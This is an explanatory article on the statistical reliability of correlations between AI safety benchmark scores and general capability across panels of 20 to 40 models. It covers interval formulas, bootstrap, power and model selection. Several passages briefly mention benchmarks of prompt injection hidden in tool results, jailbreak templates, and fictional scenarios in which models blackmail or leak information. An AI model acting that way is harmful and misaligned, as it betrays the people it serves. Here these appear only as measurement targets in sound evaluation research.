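# How reliable are correlations between AI safety scores and general capability when only a few dozen models are compared?

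## What is a safety–capability correlation, and how is it computed?

Researchers measure the safety of large language models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks on which each model earns a score. One safety benchmark measures how often a model helps with a criminal request, and another measures how often it repeats a popular falsehood. Other benchmarks test general abilities, such as mathematics, reading or factual knowledge. A capability score is a single number that summarises a model's results on these general tests. A safety–capability correlation is the correlation, across a set of models, between their scores on a safety benchmark and their capability scores. This set is called the model panel, and in published work it usually contains 20 to 40 models.

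The correlation helps judge whether a new model that scores higher on a safety test than its predecessor is safer, or only more capable in ways that the test happens to reward. A model can also appear safe because it is weak. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight agents that operate a smartphone, using several hundred moments at which the next tap could do harm, such as a page that asks for payment. AutoGLM 9B, the weakest of the eight on ordinary phone tasks, took the unsafe action in 9.5% of cases, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest, did so in 10.4%. A test that counted only harm would rate the two about equally. But Gemini chose the safe action in 62.0% of cases and AutoGLM in only 19.0%. In the remaining 71.5%, AutoGLM did nothing useful, and that kind of harmlessness may disappear once the model gets better at using the phone.

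Tang and colleagues could separate the two cases because they built a benchmark to do so. For the many existing safety benchmarks, a correlation across models is an easier check.

### From a table of scores to one correlation

In *Safetywashing*, their term for presenting capability gains as safety progress, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) set out a general procedure for this check and applied it to dozens of safety benchmarks. Their models date from 2023 and 2024, so the specific values are out of date, but the method is still the natural starting point.

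They begin with a table that has one row per model and one column per capability benchmark. Their main analysis covers 26 chat models (models tuned to follow instructions) and 12 benchmarks, including MMLU (multiple-choice questions across many academic subjects), GSM8K (school mathematics) and HellaSwag (common-sense completion of short passages). They then standardise each column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so a score of +1 means one standard deviation above the models' average on that benchmark, whatever the original units were.

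The next step compresses the 12 columns into one. Principal component analysis finds a set of weights, one per benchmark, such that the weighted sums of the models' scores spread out as widely as possible. (The squares of the weights must add up to 1, or larger weights would always win.) This set of weights is the first principal component, and the capability score of model i is its weighted sum:

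C_i = w₁z_i1 + w₂z_i2 + … + w₁₂z_i12

where z_ij is the standardised score of model i on benchmark j. Strong models tend to do well on all 12 tests, so the result behaves much like an average.

In the chat models this component captures 70.8% of the variance. Each of the 12 standardised columns has a variance of 1, so the total variance is 12, and the capability score accounts for about 8.5 of it. The 70.8% follows almost directly from how strongly the capability tests correlate with one another. Ren and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.675 between pairs of tests, and if every pair correlated at exactly that value, the first component would capture (1 + 11 × 0.675) / 12, or 70.2%. The other 30% or so is noise and ability that a single score per model leaves out. The scores run from −7.56 for Qwen-1.5 0.5B, a very small model, to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B. They have meaning only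 relative to the panel, since adding a model changes the column means and therefore every model's score.

The last step brings in the safety benchmark. Ren and colleagues first turn every safety score so that higher means safer; for a test of attacks, for example, they use the share of attacks that fail. Then they compute the Spearman correlation, written ρ, between the safety scores and the capability scores. A Spearman correlation works on ranks, runs from −1 to +1, and measures how consistently one score rises with another. Without ties its formula is

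ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Five invented models are enough to show the arithmetic.

| Model | Capability score | Safety score | Capability rank | Safety rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | 40 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | −1 | 54 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 49 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 70 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| E | 2 | 62 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

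The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 4) / (5 × 24) = 0.8. When two models tie, each takes the average of the ranks they share, and the analyst computes a Pearson correlation on the ranks. Pearson correlation on the raw scores measures how closely the points follow a straight line, while Spearman correlation equals +1 whenever one score always rises with the other, even along a curve.

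Ranks also discard the size of the gaps between scores. In the invented table, the nine points between A and C count the same as the five between C and B. A benchmark on which all models score nearly the same can therefore show a high ρ, even though the differences are too small for a developer to advertise. So Ren and colleagues also look at the slope, which is how much the safety score changes as capability rises, and regard a benchmark as a tool for safetywashing when both ρ and the slope are high.

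### The published values and the 40% line

Ren and colleagues write correlations as percentages, so 82.2% means ρ = 0.822. For comparison, they report that scores on the math sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams designed to measure much the same thing, correlate at 81.5%, and that their own capability benchmarks correlate with one another at 67.5% on average. They argue that a safety benchmark whose correlation with capability reaches this range is hard to tell apart from another capability test. They treat correlations below 40% as low, but neither comparison gives a reason to choose 40% over 30% or 50%, so the cutoff is best read as a convention.

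| Safety benchmark | What the model does | 26 chat models | 27 base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | judges everyday moral situations | 82.2% | 70.3% |
| TruthfulQA MC1 | picks the true answer where a common misconception tempts | 81.2% | 69.7% |
| MT-Bench | answers over several turns; another model grades the answers | 78.7% | 64.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | faces prompts designed to trick it into harmful answers | −31.4% | −79.2% |
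| MACHIAVELLI | plays text adventures that test for power-seeking and harm | −49.9% | −48.3% |
| WMDP biosecurity | answers questions on hazardous biology; knowledge lowers the score | −87.5% | −92.5% |

Base models are models that have not yet been tuned for chat. Ren and colleagues say that their analysis does not change markedly between base and chat models, and this is true for most rows. In the jailbreak row, however, the correlation counts as low among chat models but is strongly negative among base models.

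They take a low correlation to mean that a benchmark measures something distinct from capability, and a negative one to mean that safety gets worse as models improve. Yet they call the correlation for MACHIAVELLI low, although it is further from zero than 40%, which suggests that they apply the 40% cutoff to the signed number. That makes sense if the concern is advertising, because nobody can pass off a capability gain as a safety gain on a test where more capable models do worse. It makes less sense for judging whether a benchmark measures anything beyond capability. The correlation for WMDP biosecurity is −87.5%, so capability predicts the order of the models on it better than on any of the three benchmarks at the top of the table.

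As a second check, Ren and colleagues correlated the safety scores with training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, for the 21 chat models where they could obtain an estimate. The correlations were 81.6% for ETHICS, 83.1% for TruthfulQA MC1 and −91.1% for WMDP biosecurity, similar to those with the capability score.

They conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined track general capability closely enough to permit safetywashing. These include benchmarks of moral knowledge, truthfulness and human preference, but not most tests of bias and jailbreak resistance. They propose that every new safety benchmark should report its correlation with capability, and that designers should look for safety properties that do not rise with capability. Their example is calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. On MMLU, the Brier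 score, a common measure of calibration, has a 95.5% correlation with accuracy across chat models, because its formula includes accuracy. The root-mean-square calibration error, which leaves accuracy out, has a 20.1% correlation.

Ren and colleagues also conclude that if a benchmark captures a safety property well and correlates highly with capability, better models will probably have that property without special effort, and safety researchers may do more good elsewhere. They report the correlations as percentages, without confidence intervals, standard errors or p-values anywhere in the paper or its appendix, although a panel of 26 models leaves room for considerable sampling error.

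Later benchmark papers also report such correlations. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from the same research group, compares what models state under pressure to lie with what they answer when asked neutrally. Across 27 models, the Spearman correlation with training compute was −59.9% for honesty and 87.3% for factual accuracy. *PropensityBench* (2025), a test of latent safety risks in models that act as agents, reports a Pearson correlation of about 0.10 between safety and a model's rating on LMArena, a leaderboard where users vote between pairs of answers.

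These values are hard to compare because each paper uses a different stand-in for capability. A benchmark can even count as a safety measure in one paper and a capability measure in another. The 2024 study treats the same leaderboard, then called Chatbot Arena, as an alignment benchmark and reports a capability correlation of 62.1% for it.

### Taking capability out of a safety score

A safety–capability correlation describes a benchmark across a whole panel of models. It does not show which models are safer than expected for their capability, or whether a safety score predicts anything that capability alone does not.

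For the first purpose analysts use a residualized safety score, which is a model's safety score minus the score predicted from its capability. With a straight-line prediction,

e_i = S_i − (a + b·C_i)

where S_i is the safety score of model i, C_i its capability score, and a and b the intercept and slope of the least-squares line through the panel. In the invented example b is 6 and a is 55. The line predicts safety scores of 43, 49, 55, 61 and 67 for models A to E, which leaves residualized scores of −3, +5, −6, +9 and −5. Model E had the second-highest raw safety score and now comes fourth. Model A, last on the raw test, rises to third, because the line predicts only 43 for a model that weak. Neither model has changed its behaviour; only the standard of comparison has.

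The second purpose calls for a partial correlation, the correlation between two scores after the part of each that a third score predicts has been removed. Suppose Y is some outside outcome, such as how a model behaves in a separate jailbreak test. The partial correlation between the safety score S and the outcome Y, adjusting for capability C, is

r(S,Y·C) = (r(S,Y) − r(S,C) × r(Y,C)) / √((1 − r(S,C)²) × (1 − r(Y,C)²))

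If safety and outcome correlate at 0.6, and each correlates at 0.7 with capability, the numerator is 0.6 − 0.49 and the denominator is 0.51. The partial correlation is 0.22, so capability accounts for most of the raw correlation. The adjustment can also raise a correlation. If capability correlates at 0.6 with safety and at −0.4 with the outcome, a raw correlation of 0.1 becomes 0.46, because those opposite-signed correlations had masked the link. The formula gives exactly the same result as regressing both scores on capability and correlating the residuals.

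Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, use a rank-based version. They rank the models on safety, outcome and capability, regress the safety ranks and the outcome ranks on the capability ranks, and compute a Spearman correlation between the two sets of residuals. The last step is more traditionally a Pearson correlation. They computed three estimates both ways on a panel of 18 models, and the results differed by at most 0.08.

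Ren and colleagues stress a practical problem with both kinds of adjustment, that people stop making them. They recall that early researchers on the robustness of image recognition to corrupted images proposed metrics that controlled for general ability, but follow-up work drifted back to metrics that did not. They therefore prefer benchmarks with the control built into the design. Such a design doesn't help a developer who must interpret existing scores, which is the situation Wang and colleagues address.

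### The audit by Wang and colleagues

A developer may compare models on one safety score when choosing one for an agent, a system that acts through tools rather than only answering questions. Wang and colleagues asked whether one agent-safety benchmark can substitute for another in that choice, how strongly each correlates with capability, and whether the scores provide information beyond capability. They ran the benchmarks themselves, with the official code and scoring, on up to 22 models that nine developers released in 2024 and 2025. Six of the 22 come from OpenAI.

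Wang and colleagues use a simpler capability score than a principal component. They gave every model the same 500 questions from MMLU and the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science problems, then standardised the two results and averaged them. In their paper, "adjusted for capability" means adjusted for this average. Both tests measure static knowledge, and they point out that neither covers tool use or planning. The score exists for 21 of the 22 models because DeepSeek-R1 did not produce stable answers on GPQA.

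| Test | What it records | Models with a score |
|---|---|---|
| R-Judge | how well the model labels 571 stored agent records as safe or unsafe | 21 |
| InjecAgent | resistance to malicious instructions hidden in tool results, 300 items | 22 |
| AgentHarm | how little of 44 harmful multi-step tasks the agent completes | 19 |
| AgentDojo | resistance to hidden instructions in a simulated environment, 100 items | 5 |
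| τ²-bench (outside criterion) | success on 40 multi-turn retail tasks | 20 |
| Misalignment scenarios (outside criterion) | avoidance of blackmail or leaking in 100 decisions in fictional settings | 21 |
| Jailbreak test (outside criterion) | safety on 50 forbidden prompts under three jailbreak templates | 22 |

The first four rows are the benchmarks being audited. AgentHarm and AgentDojo require models that can call tools, so the benchmarks don't all cover the same models. Only 18 models have scores on all three of R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm.

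Of the three outside criteria, task success on τ²-bench measures ordinary competence. A safety score that still predicted it after adjustment would probably be measuring ability that MMLU and GPQA miss. The jailbreak test and AgentHarm both score compliance with harmful requests, so their results should agree if both tests work. Wang and colleagues had no firm expectation about how R-Judge or InjecAgent would relate to the misalignment scenarios, and they treat those comparisons as exploratory.

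AgentHarm has the same problem as the phone-agent example. Its score depends on how much of a harmful task the agent finishes, so an agent that tries to do harm and fails counts as safe. Adjusting for scores on a knowledge test can correct for this incompetence only to the extent that the test measures it.

Wang and colleagues ran each model once per test. In July 2026 they enlarged the panel in two stages, to 41 models from 12 developers, counting only models with capability scores. They ran the new models on the capability tests, the jailbreak test and the misalignment scenarios, none of which need tool use, and all but one model gave usable results on the misalignment scenarios. They also ran R-Judge on eight first-stage candidates, but they did not run the other three agent-safety benchmarks or τ²-bench on the new models. They wrote down hypotheses before each stage, but they label all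 their analyses exploratory because they planned the second stage after seeing results from the first and nobody outside the team time-stamped the notes.

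## How uncertain is a correlation computed from 20 to 40 models?

Ren and colleagues computed their published correlations from 26 chat models, and another 26 of the same general kind would have given somewhat different numbers. Standard formulas give approximate confidence intervals for the published values using only the correlation and the number of models. These formulas treat each model as an independent draw, but models from one developer often resemble each other, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

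### An interval from the Fisher transformation

A correlation cannot go past +1 or −1. When the true value is strong, estimates from small samples crowd against that limit and trail off on the other side, so a plain "estimate plus or minus a margin" has the wrong shape. The Fisher transformation, named after the statistician Ronald Fisher, stretches the scale near its ends and removes most of the lopsidedness:

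z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

A correlation of 0 stays at 0, while 0.40 becomes 0.42 and 0.875 becomes 1.35. On this scale a Pearson correlation has a standard error (the typical size of its sampling error) of about 1/√(n − 3), however strong it is. Spearman correlations vary a little more. Bonett and Wright (2000), in *Sample Size Requirements for Estimating Pearson, Kendall and Spearman Correlations*, proposed an improved standard error for them:

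SE = √((1 + ρ²/2) / (n − 3))

For ρ = 0.40 and n = 26, the transformed value is 0.424 and the standard error is √(1.08/23) = 0.217. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, from −0.001 to 0.848. Converting both ends back with r = (e^(2z) − 1)/(e^(2z) + 1) gives 0.00 to 0.69. So a benchmark exactly at Ren and colleagues' 40% line could have a true correlation with capability of zero, or one as high as the average correlation between two of their capability tests.

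The same steps give intervals for their other published values, assuming that all 26 models had scores.

| Benchmark | ρ | 95% interval | Does the interval include +0.40? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | 0.822 | 0.60 to 0.93 | no, all above |
| MT-Bench | 0.787 | 0.53 to 0.91 | no, all above |
| AdvGLUE (language tasks with misleading edits) | 0.655 | 0.32 to 0.84 | yes |
| AdvGLUE++ (stronger edits) | 0.458 | 0.07 to 0.73 | yes |
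| Discrim-Eval (bias in decisions) | 0.332 | −0.07 to 0.64 | yes |
| CrowS-Pairs (stereotypes) | 0.285 | −0.12 to 0.61 | yes |
| Calibration error on MMLU (against accuracy) | 0.201 | −0.21 to 0.55 | yes |
| Human-written jailbreaks | −0.314 | −0.63 to 0.09 | no, all below |
| MACHIAVELLI | −0.499 | −0.75 to −0.11 | no, all below |
| WMDP biosecurity | −0.875 | −0.95 to −0.70 | no, all below |

The strong positive correlations are clearly above 0.40 even after accounting for uncertainty, but the low positive ones are not clearly below it. With 26 models, an observed correlation must be at least about 0.71 for its whole confidence interval to lie above 0.40, and at most about 0.01 for its whole interval to lie below. For any value in between, the true correlation could be on either side of 0.40. Ren and colleagues conclude that bias benchmarks are generally not prone to safetywashing, based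 on correlations of 0.332, 0.285 and, for a test called BBQ Ambiguous, −0.373. The first two are compatible with true correlations above 0.60.

If the cutoff applies to the absolute value of a correlation, only WMDP's, of the three negative correlations, is clearly on one side of it. The intervals for jailbreaks and MACHIAVELLI both include −0.40.

The gap between the correlations for chat models (−0.314) and base models (−0.792) on the jailbreak test is harder to explain by chance. On the Fisher scale they differ by 0.75, about 2.4 standard errors if the panels were independent. This calculation is rough because many of the chat models are tuned versions of the base models, so the panels aren't independent. But the correlation probably differs between the two groups.

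### The bootstrap

The bootstrap replaces the formula with repeated computation. For a panel of 26 models it works as follows:

1. Draw 26 models from the panel at random, with replacement, keeping each model's two scores together. Some models come up twice or more and others drop out, so a resample holds about 17 different models on average.
2. Rank the resample afresh and compute ρ.
3. Repeat this several thousand times.
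4. Sort the results and take the values that cut off the lowest and highest 2.5%. These two values form the percentile interval.

The bootstrap needs no assumption about the shape of the score distributions, but it works poorly on small panels. Take the five invented models of the previous section, where ρ = 0.8. A resample of A, A, C, D and E gives ρ = 0.89, while B, B, C, C and D gives 0.11. A third resample, A, A, B, D and D, gives exactly 1, because the two rankings disagree only on the order of B and C and the order of D and E, and this resample contains neither full pair. About 27% of all possible resamples contain neither full pair. The upper end of the percentile interval is therefore 1.00, although the original data show that the two rankings do not match perfectly.

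If the two rankings match perfectly, every bootstrap resample gives ρ = 1, so the interval has zero width whether the panel has five models or fifty. Intervals are also too narrow for any correlation near ±1, though less severely. Repeated models in a resample also create ties that the original data did not have.

Tied scores are also a problem for the formula. Ruscio (2008), in *Constructing Confidence Intervals for Spearman's Rank Correlation with Ordinal Data*, notes that formula-based intervals contain the true value about as often as they should for continuous data, but do worse for ordinal data, which fall into a few ordered levels. Safety scores can behave like ordinal data. When Wang and colleagues used a single jailbreak template, 11 of their 22 models refused every request and so shared one rank. They switched to an average over three templates, which left no model at the maximum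 score.

The bootstrap and the Bonett–Wright formula can agree well on panels of realistic size. Wang and colleagues report a correlation of +0.34 between capability and jailbreak safety over 41 models, with a bootstrap interval of 0.03 to 0.60. The formula gives 0.03 to 0.59. For capability and avoidance of blackmail and leaking, the correlation over 21 models is −0.44, and the bootstrap interval of −0.85 to 0.09 is wider than the formula's −0.74 to 0.01. When the two differ, it is more prudent to quote the wider interval.

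The share of bootstrap resamples whose correlation has the opposite sign is not a p-value, because the resamples scatter around the observed correlation rather than around zero. Wang and colleagues don't treat it as one, and instead compute p-values with a permutation test, which shuffles one set of scores among the models many times to show how large a correlation can arise when the two sets of scores are unrelated.

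### More test questions do not add models

An analyst can also apply the bootstrap to the test questions, drawing new sets of questions while keeping the models the same. This estimates how much each model's score would change on another set of similar questions, whereas resampling models estimates how much the correlation would change with another set of similar models.

Wang and colleagues scored models on R-Judge by specificity, the share of harmless agent records that a model correctly calls harmless. When they resampled the stored records, the new rankings of the models correlated with the original at 0.99 on average. For AgentHarm the figure was 0.97. Yet the correlation between the R-Judge and AgentHarm scores changed completely as more models joined the panel.

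The Bonett–Wright formula for a correlation's uncertainty includes the number of models, n, but not the number of questions. Doubling the length of a safety benchmark makes each score more precise, but with 26 models n − 3 is still 23. Narrow error bars computed from 5,000 test items are therefore little evidence that a correlation across models is precise.

### Two correlations that did not last

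Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm safety across seven models, which suggested that models that judge harmless records well are more willing to carry out harmful tasks. Across 18 models, the correlation was +0.02.

The early figure came from only seven models and was weak evidence from the start. Its Bonett–Wright interval runs from −0.95 to 0.31, which includes the later value, although the formula is not very reliable with so few models. Two unrelated scores would show a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, in about one in eight samples of seven models. Wang and colleagues also drew random sets of seven from their 18 models. A quarter of the sets had a correlation of 0.5 or more in absolute value, which is about the share expected from unrelated scores on seven independent models.

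R-Judge specificity correlated with MMLU at 0.85 across the first nine models, but at 0.16 across 20. The interval at nine models, roughly 0.31 to 0.98, excludes the later estimate. One likely reason is that the first nine were not a random draw from the 20. Another is that people tend to notice a correlation among a few models because it is large. The 20-model estimate is also imprecise, with an interval from −0.31 to 0.56.

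A small panel can be enough to detect a large difference between correlations. On 20 models, Wang and colleagues found that capability correlates at +0.60 with success on retail tasks and at −0.41 with avoiding blackmail and leaking, a difference of about 1. The difference kept its sign in every random subset of ten models they drew. These subsets all came from one panel, though, so they can't show what would happen with a quite different set of models.

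### Power, and why a null result is not independence

The power of a test is the chance that it detects a correlation of a given size when that correlation exists. For the usual 5% threshold and 80% power, the smallest detectable correlation has a Fisher-transformed value of about (1.96 + 0.84)/√(n − 3), where n is the number of models. With n = 18 that is 0.72, which converts back to a correlation of 0.62, the figure Wang and colleagues give. They also simulated the power to detect a true correlation of 0.4 and found it to be about 0.35, so a study like theirs would miss such a correlation about two times in three.

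The table gives approximate values for other panel sizes. The two power columns use the simpler Pearson standard error, so they are slightly optimistic for Spearman correlations.

| Models | Interval around an observed ρ of 0.40 | Power if the true value is 0.40 | Smallest correlation detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | −0.53 to 0.89 | 0.14 | 0.89 |
| 18 | −0.10 to 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.62 |
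| 26 | 0.00 to 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 40 | 0.09 to 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.43 |
| 250 | 0.29 to 0.50 | above 0.99 | 0.18 |

Going from 26 models to 40 shrinks the margin of error by only about a fifth, because the margin shrinks with the square root of the number of models. MRC CBU's *Table of sample sizes required*, a statistics page from a British research unit, gives a rule of thumb that 8/r² cases are enough for 80% power with a Pearson correlation. For r = 0.4, that is 50 models.

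A correlation that is not statistically significant is therefore weak evidence by itself that two scores are unrelated. Wang and colleagues found no significant link between any of their three widely used safety benchmarks and success on the retail tasks after adjusting for capability. The largest adjusted correlation was −0.23, for AgentHarm over 19 models. The adjustment uses one more degree of freedom, so the standard error becomes 1/√(n − 4), and the 95% interval runs from about −0.63 to 0.27, which leaves room for a fairly strong negative relation. Wang and colleagues say that their null result does not establish that the benchmarks measure something separate from task ability.

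To support a claim of independence, an analyst first has to choose bounds within which a correlation would be too small to matter, then check that the whole confidence interval lies inside them. With bounds of −0.2 and +0.2, a 95% interval would fit only with about 97 models or more, even if the observed correlation were exactly zero. With bounds of −0.4 and +0.4, 25 models would be enough, but again only if the observed correlation were almost exactly zero. With 20 to 40 models, an analyst can therefore show that a benchmark tracks capability closely, but can hardly ever show that it doesn't track capability at all.

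### How many models would be enough?

In *At what sample size do correlations stabilize?*, Schönbrodt and Perugini (2013) used simulations to study a similar problem in psychology, where the samples are people. In one of their own data sets, the correlation between two questionnaire scales was 0.69 after 20 participants and 0.26 after 274. They also note that a correlation of 0.40 in a sample of 25 is statistically significant, but its 90% confidence interval runs from 0.07 to 0.65.

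The simulation used populations of a million cases with known correlations from 0.1 to 0.7. It drew 100,000 samples of 1,000 cases from each population and recomputed the correlation after each added case, starting from the twentieth. A correlation counted as stable from the sample size after which it stayed within a set tolerance of the true value. With a true correlation of 0.4 and a tolerance of ±0.10, 80% of the samples had stabilized by 181 cases. With a true correlation of 0.2, this took 238 cases. The paper's general advice is to aim for about 250 cases and rarely to go below 150.

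The original code contained an error, according to *corEvol*, nicebread's public repository with the corrected code. A misplaced parenthesis made the program skip the Fisher transformation, so the corridor was a plain ±0.10 on the correlation scale. Rerunning the simulation without the transformation closely reproduces the published table. With the transformation, the requirement is about 260 cases whatever the true correlation. According to the correction, the untransformed scale is the better choice anyway.

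At 80% confidence, every correlation in the published table needs at least 65 cases to settle within ±0.10, so 20 to 40 models are too few. The minimum of 65 is for a true correlation of 0.7. If an error of ±0.20 is acceptable, 34 cases are enough for a true correlation of 0.5 and 25 for one of 0.6. This criterion is stricter than an ordinary confidence interval because the running correlation must stay within the range as more cases are added, so the Bonett–Wright intervals are a better guide to the uncertainty of a single published value. Adding cases is also harder than in psychology, where researchers can recruit more participants, because there are not 250 independent frontier models to test.

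### Many tests at once, and correlations that look too large

Ren and colleagues list more than 100 correlations for chat models in their appendix. With 26 models, a correlation passes the usual 5% significance threshold at about ±0.39, which happens to be close to their 40% line. If no benchmark had any true relation to capability, about five in every 100 correlations would still pass.

The simplest way to account for running many tests is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. For 100 tests, this raises the correlation needed for significance to about 0.63. ETHICS, TruthfulQA MC1, MT-Bench and WMDP clear this threshold comfortably, so the number of tests does not threaten the main finding about them, but AdvGLUE++ and MACHIAVELLI do not reach it.

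A long list of correlations also makes selective reporting easier. Ren and colleagues sent chat models harmful requests from HarmBench, both directly and with three kinds of jailbreak, and split the results by type of harm. This produced 28 of the chat-model correlations, ranging from +0.07 to −0.57. Someone could cite the strongest as evidence that jailbreak resistance clearly worsens with capability, even though another entry in the same table suggests no relation. The entries are also not independent, because they all use the same models, so one chat model with unusual refusal training can shift most of them together.

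Wang and colleagues tested nine pairings of a safety benchmark with an outside criterion, adjusting for capability. Eight gave p-values of 0.11 or more. The ninth, between AgentHarm and the jailbreak test, gave a correlation of 0.72 over 19 models with a p-value of 0.0005, which would survive a Bonferroni correction for 90 tests. They still make no claim about the set as a whole, because a correction requires a known number of tests and they added tests as the study went on. The p-value is also calculated as if the models were independent, and the evidence is weaker when they resample all of a developer's models together.

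A statistically significant correlation from a small sample is likely to be too large. Suppose the true correlation is 0.40 and a study has 18 models. Only an observed value of about 0.47 or more reaches significance, so every significant positive result overstates the true correlation. On a normal approximation, the significant results average about 0.59, nearly 50% above the true value. With 26 models they still average about 0.52. Statisticians call this a Type M (magnitude) error. R-bloggers' *At what sample size do correlations stabilize?*, a post about the 2013 simulations, explains that a significance test establishes the sign of a correlation, but accurately estimating its size takes a much larger sample.

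The same selection happens without a formal test. When a researcher follows up the most striking correlation in a small set of models, chance has usually helped inflate it, so it will probably shrink as models are added.

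## How much does the answer depend on which models are included?

The intervals in the last section assume that the models in a panel were drawn at random from some larger group, but researchers use the models they can run. Ren and colleagues left closed models such as GPT-4o out of their main analysis because their evaluation software did not always support them and because they had trouble calculating the models' log probabilities, which measure how likely a model is to give each possible answer. When they added GPT-4o as a check, using ten of their 12 capability benchmarks, it scored clearly above every open model. Their main panel therefore lacked the top of the capability range that existed in 2024.

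### What a panel stands for

An analyst can treat the correlation as describing only the models in the panel. Wang and colleagues do this when they compare the rankings that different agent-safety benchmarks give, and they call the results "fixed-roster descriptions". The choice of models then adds no sampling error. The only uncertainty comes from measurement, since a second run or different test questions would give slightly different scores. Such a description is enough for a developer choosing among exactly these models, but it can't support a general claim such as "this benchmark mostly measures capability".

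To generalize a correlation beyond the models compared, the analyst has to say which larger population it is meant to describe. If that population is a finite list, such as 60 chat models released in a given period, and the panel is a random sample of 26 of them, the standard error is multiplied by √(1 − 26/60), or about 0.75. If the panel includes all 60, the standard error is zero because the correlation describes the whole population. The formula doesn't hold for a panel chosen for convenience.

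Generalizing to future models is harder still, because nobody can sample from them. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, point out that the population a policy affects always differs from the one researchers studied, if only because the world changes in between. Their examples come from economics, but the problem is worse for language models, where a panel of models can be out of date within a year. Ren and colleagues make an inference about future models when they advise safety researchers not to work on a property that already rises with capability. They also recommend reassessing benchmarks regularly as new training techniques arrive, which suggests they do not expect the correlations to stay fixed.

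One way to make the results depend less on any one developer is to compare as varied a set of models as possible. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 56 benchmarks on 53 chat models from 31 model families. The open models range from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). But including such a wide range of models also affects the size of the correlations.

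### Range restriction

Suppose that a safety score rises with capability along a straight line, with the same scatter around the line everywhere. The correlation compares the variation that the line produces with the variation from the scatter. If an analyst keeps only models of similar capability, the line and the scatter stay the same, but the line now produces less variation and the correlation falls. This is range restriction. If r is the correlation in the full panel and u is the capability spread of the narrow panel divided by that of the full one, the new correlation is

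r′ = u·r / √(1 − r² + u²·r²)

For r = 0.70 and u = 0.5, the numerator is 0.35 and the denominator is √(0.51 + 0.1225) = 0.795, so the correlation falls to 0.44.

| Correlation in the full panel | Three quarters of the spread | Half | A quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.24 |
| 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.34 |

An analyst can easily halve the spread by accident. The 26 chat models in Ren and colleagues' panel include eight sizes of Qwen-1.5, from 0.5 to 110 billion parameters. The standard deviation of capability scores is about 3.0 across all 26 models but about 1.4 among the 13 strongest. By the formula, the correlation of 0.82 between ETHICS and capability would drop to about 0.56 among those 13. With so few models, the 95% interval around 0.56 runs from −0.03 to 0.86, so an analyst who tested only these models might well have reported no significant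 link.

The smallest Qwen model accounts for a quarter of the variance in those capability scores, so it gets a lot of weight in a Pearson correlation. A Spearman correlation uses only its rank, which is last.

The best models score so close together on many established benchmarks that small gaps often reflect noise, according to *Benchmark Health Index* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The paper uses scores that developers published for 117 models released between 2025 and April 2026. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the middle 80% of models lie within about 14 percentage points. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions, the middle 80% span about 30 points. The comparison is loose because developers choose which results to publish, so each benchmark covers different models. Still, a capability score built from older tests would probably vary less across a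 panel of frontier models than one built from harder tests.

A benchmark can correlate with capability at 0.8 across a wide range of models and at 0.4 across frontier models alone, and both figures can be correct. The higher figure mostly reflects the difference between very small models and large ones, so the lower one is more useful to someone choosing among five frontier models.

Range restriction can't explain every low correlation. *PropensityBench* reports a correlation of 0.10 between safety and LMArena rating and concludes that capability is "largely decoupled" from safety. For range restriction alone to shrink a correlation of 0.70 among all models to 0.10, the panel's ratings would have to be only about a tenth as spread out as those of all models. This calculation also makes the strong assumption that safety and rating are linearly related, and the formula can fail badly when they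 aren't, as the AgentHarm scores below show.

### Removing one model, or a few

The simplest way to check how much a correlation depends on any one model is to remove each model in turn and recompute it. Wang and colleagues did this on their enlarged panel. The correlation between capability and jailbreak safety was 0.34 over 41 models and stayed between 0.30 and 0.39. The correlation between capability and avoiding blackmail or leaking was −0.16 over 40 models and stayed between −0.25 and −0.12.

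These ranges are much narrower than the bootstrap intervals (0.03 to 0.60 for jailbreak safety) and do not replace them. They are narrow because each calculation still uses 40 of the same 41 models. The jackknife, a standard method, estimates the standard error as roughly √(n − 1) times the typical shift from removing one model. With 41 models that factor is 6.3, so typical shifts of 0.02 imply a standard error of about 0.13. A narrow range means that the result doesn't depend on any single model, but it is weak evidence of what the correlation would be in another 41 models.

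Leaving out one model at a time can also expose a problem that a bootstrap interval misses. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) correlates a measure of harmful behaviour after reinforcement learning (training by reward) with each model's capability score in three training environments. The bootstrap interval excludes zero in all three, but in one of them, PoliticalQA, leaving out a single model brings the correlation down to 0.10. This is probably because the bootstrap drew one training run per model each time, so the interval covers the variation between runs of the same models but not the effect of which models were included.

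Broderick and colleagues look for the smallest share of the data whose removal would change an estimate by a chosen amount, for example enough to reverse its sign. For a given share of the data, they call the group whose removal changes the estimate most the Most Influential Set. In a study of small loans in Mexico, removing one household of 16,500 reversed the sign of the estimated average effect on profit. Broderick and colleagues found that standard errors do not capture this sensitivity and that it does not go away as the data grow. It can arise without outliers or a wrong model, whenever the effect is small relative to the noise in the data.

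There are only 17,901 ways to remove one to four models from a panel of 26, and a laptop can recompute the rank correlation for all of them in seconds. Larger studies need an approximation, such as the one Broderick and colleagues developed, because checking every subset is impractical. Testing every way to remove four observations from 400 would take over a billion analyses, or 33 years at one second each.

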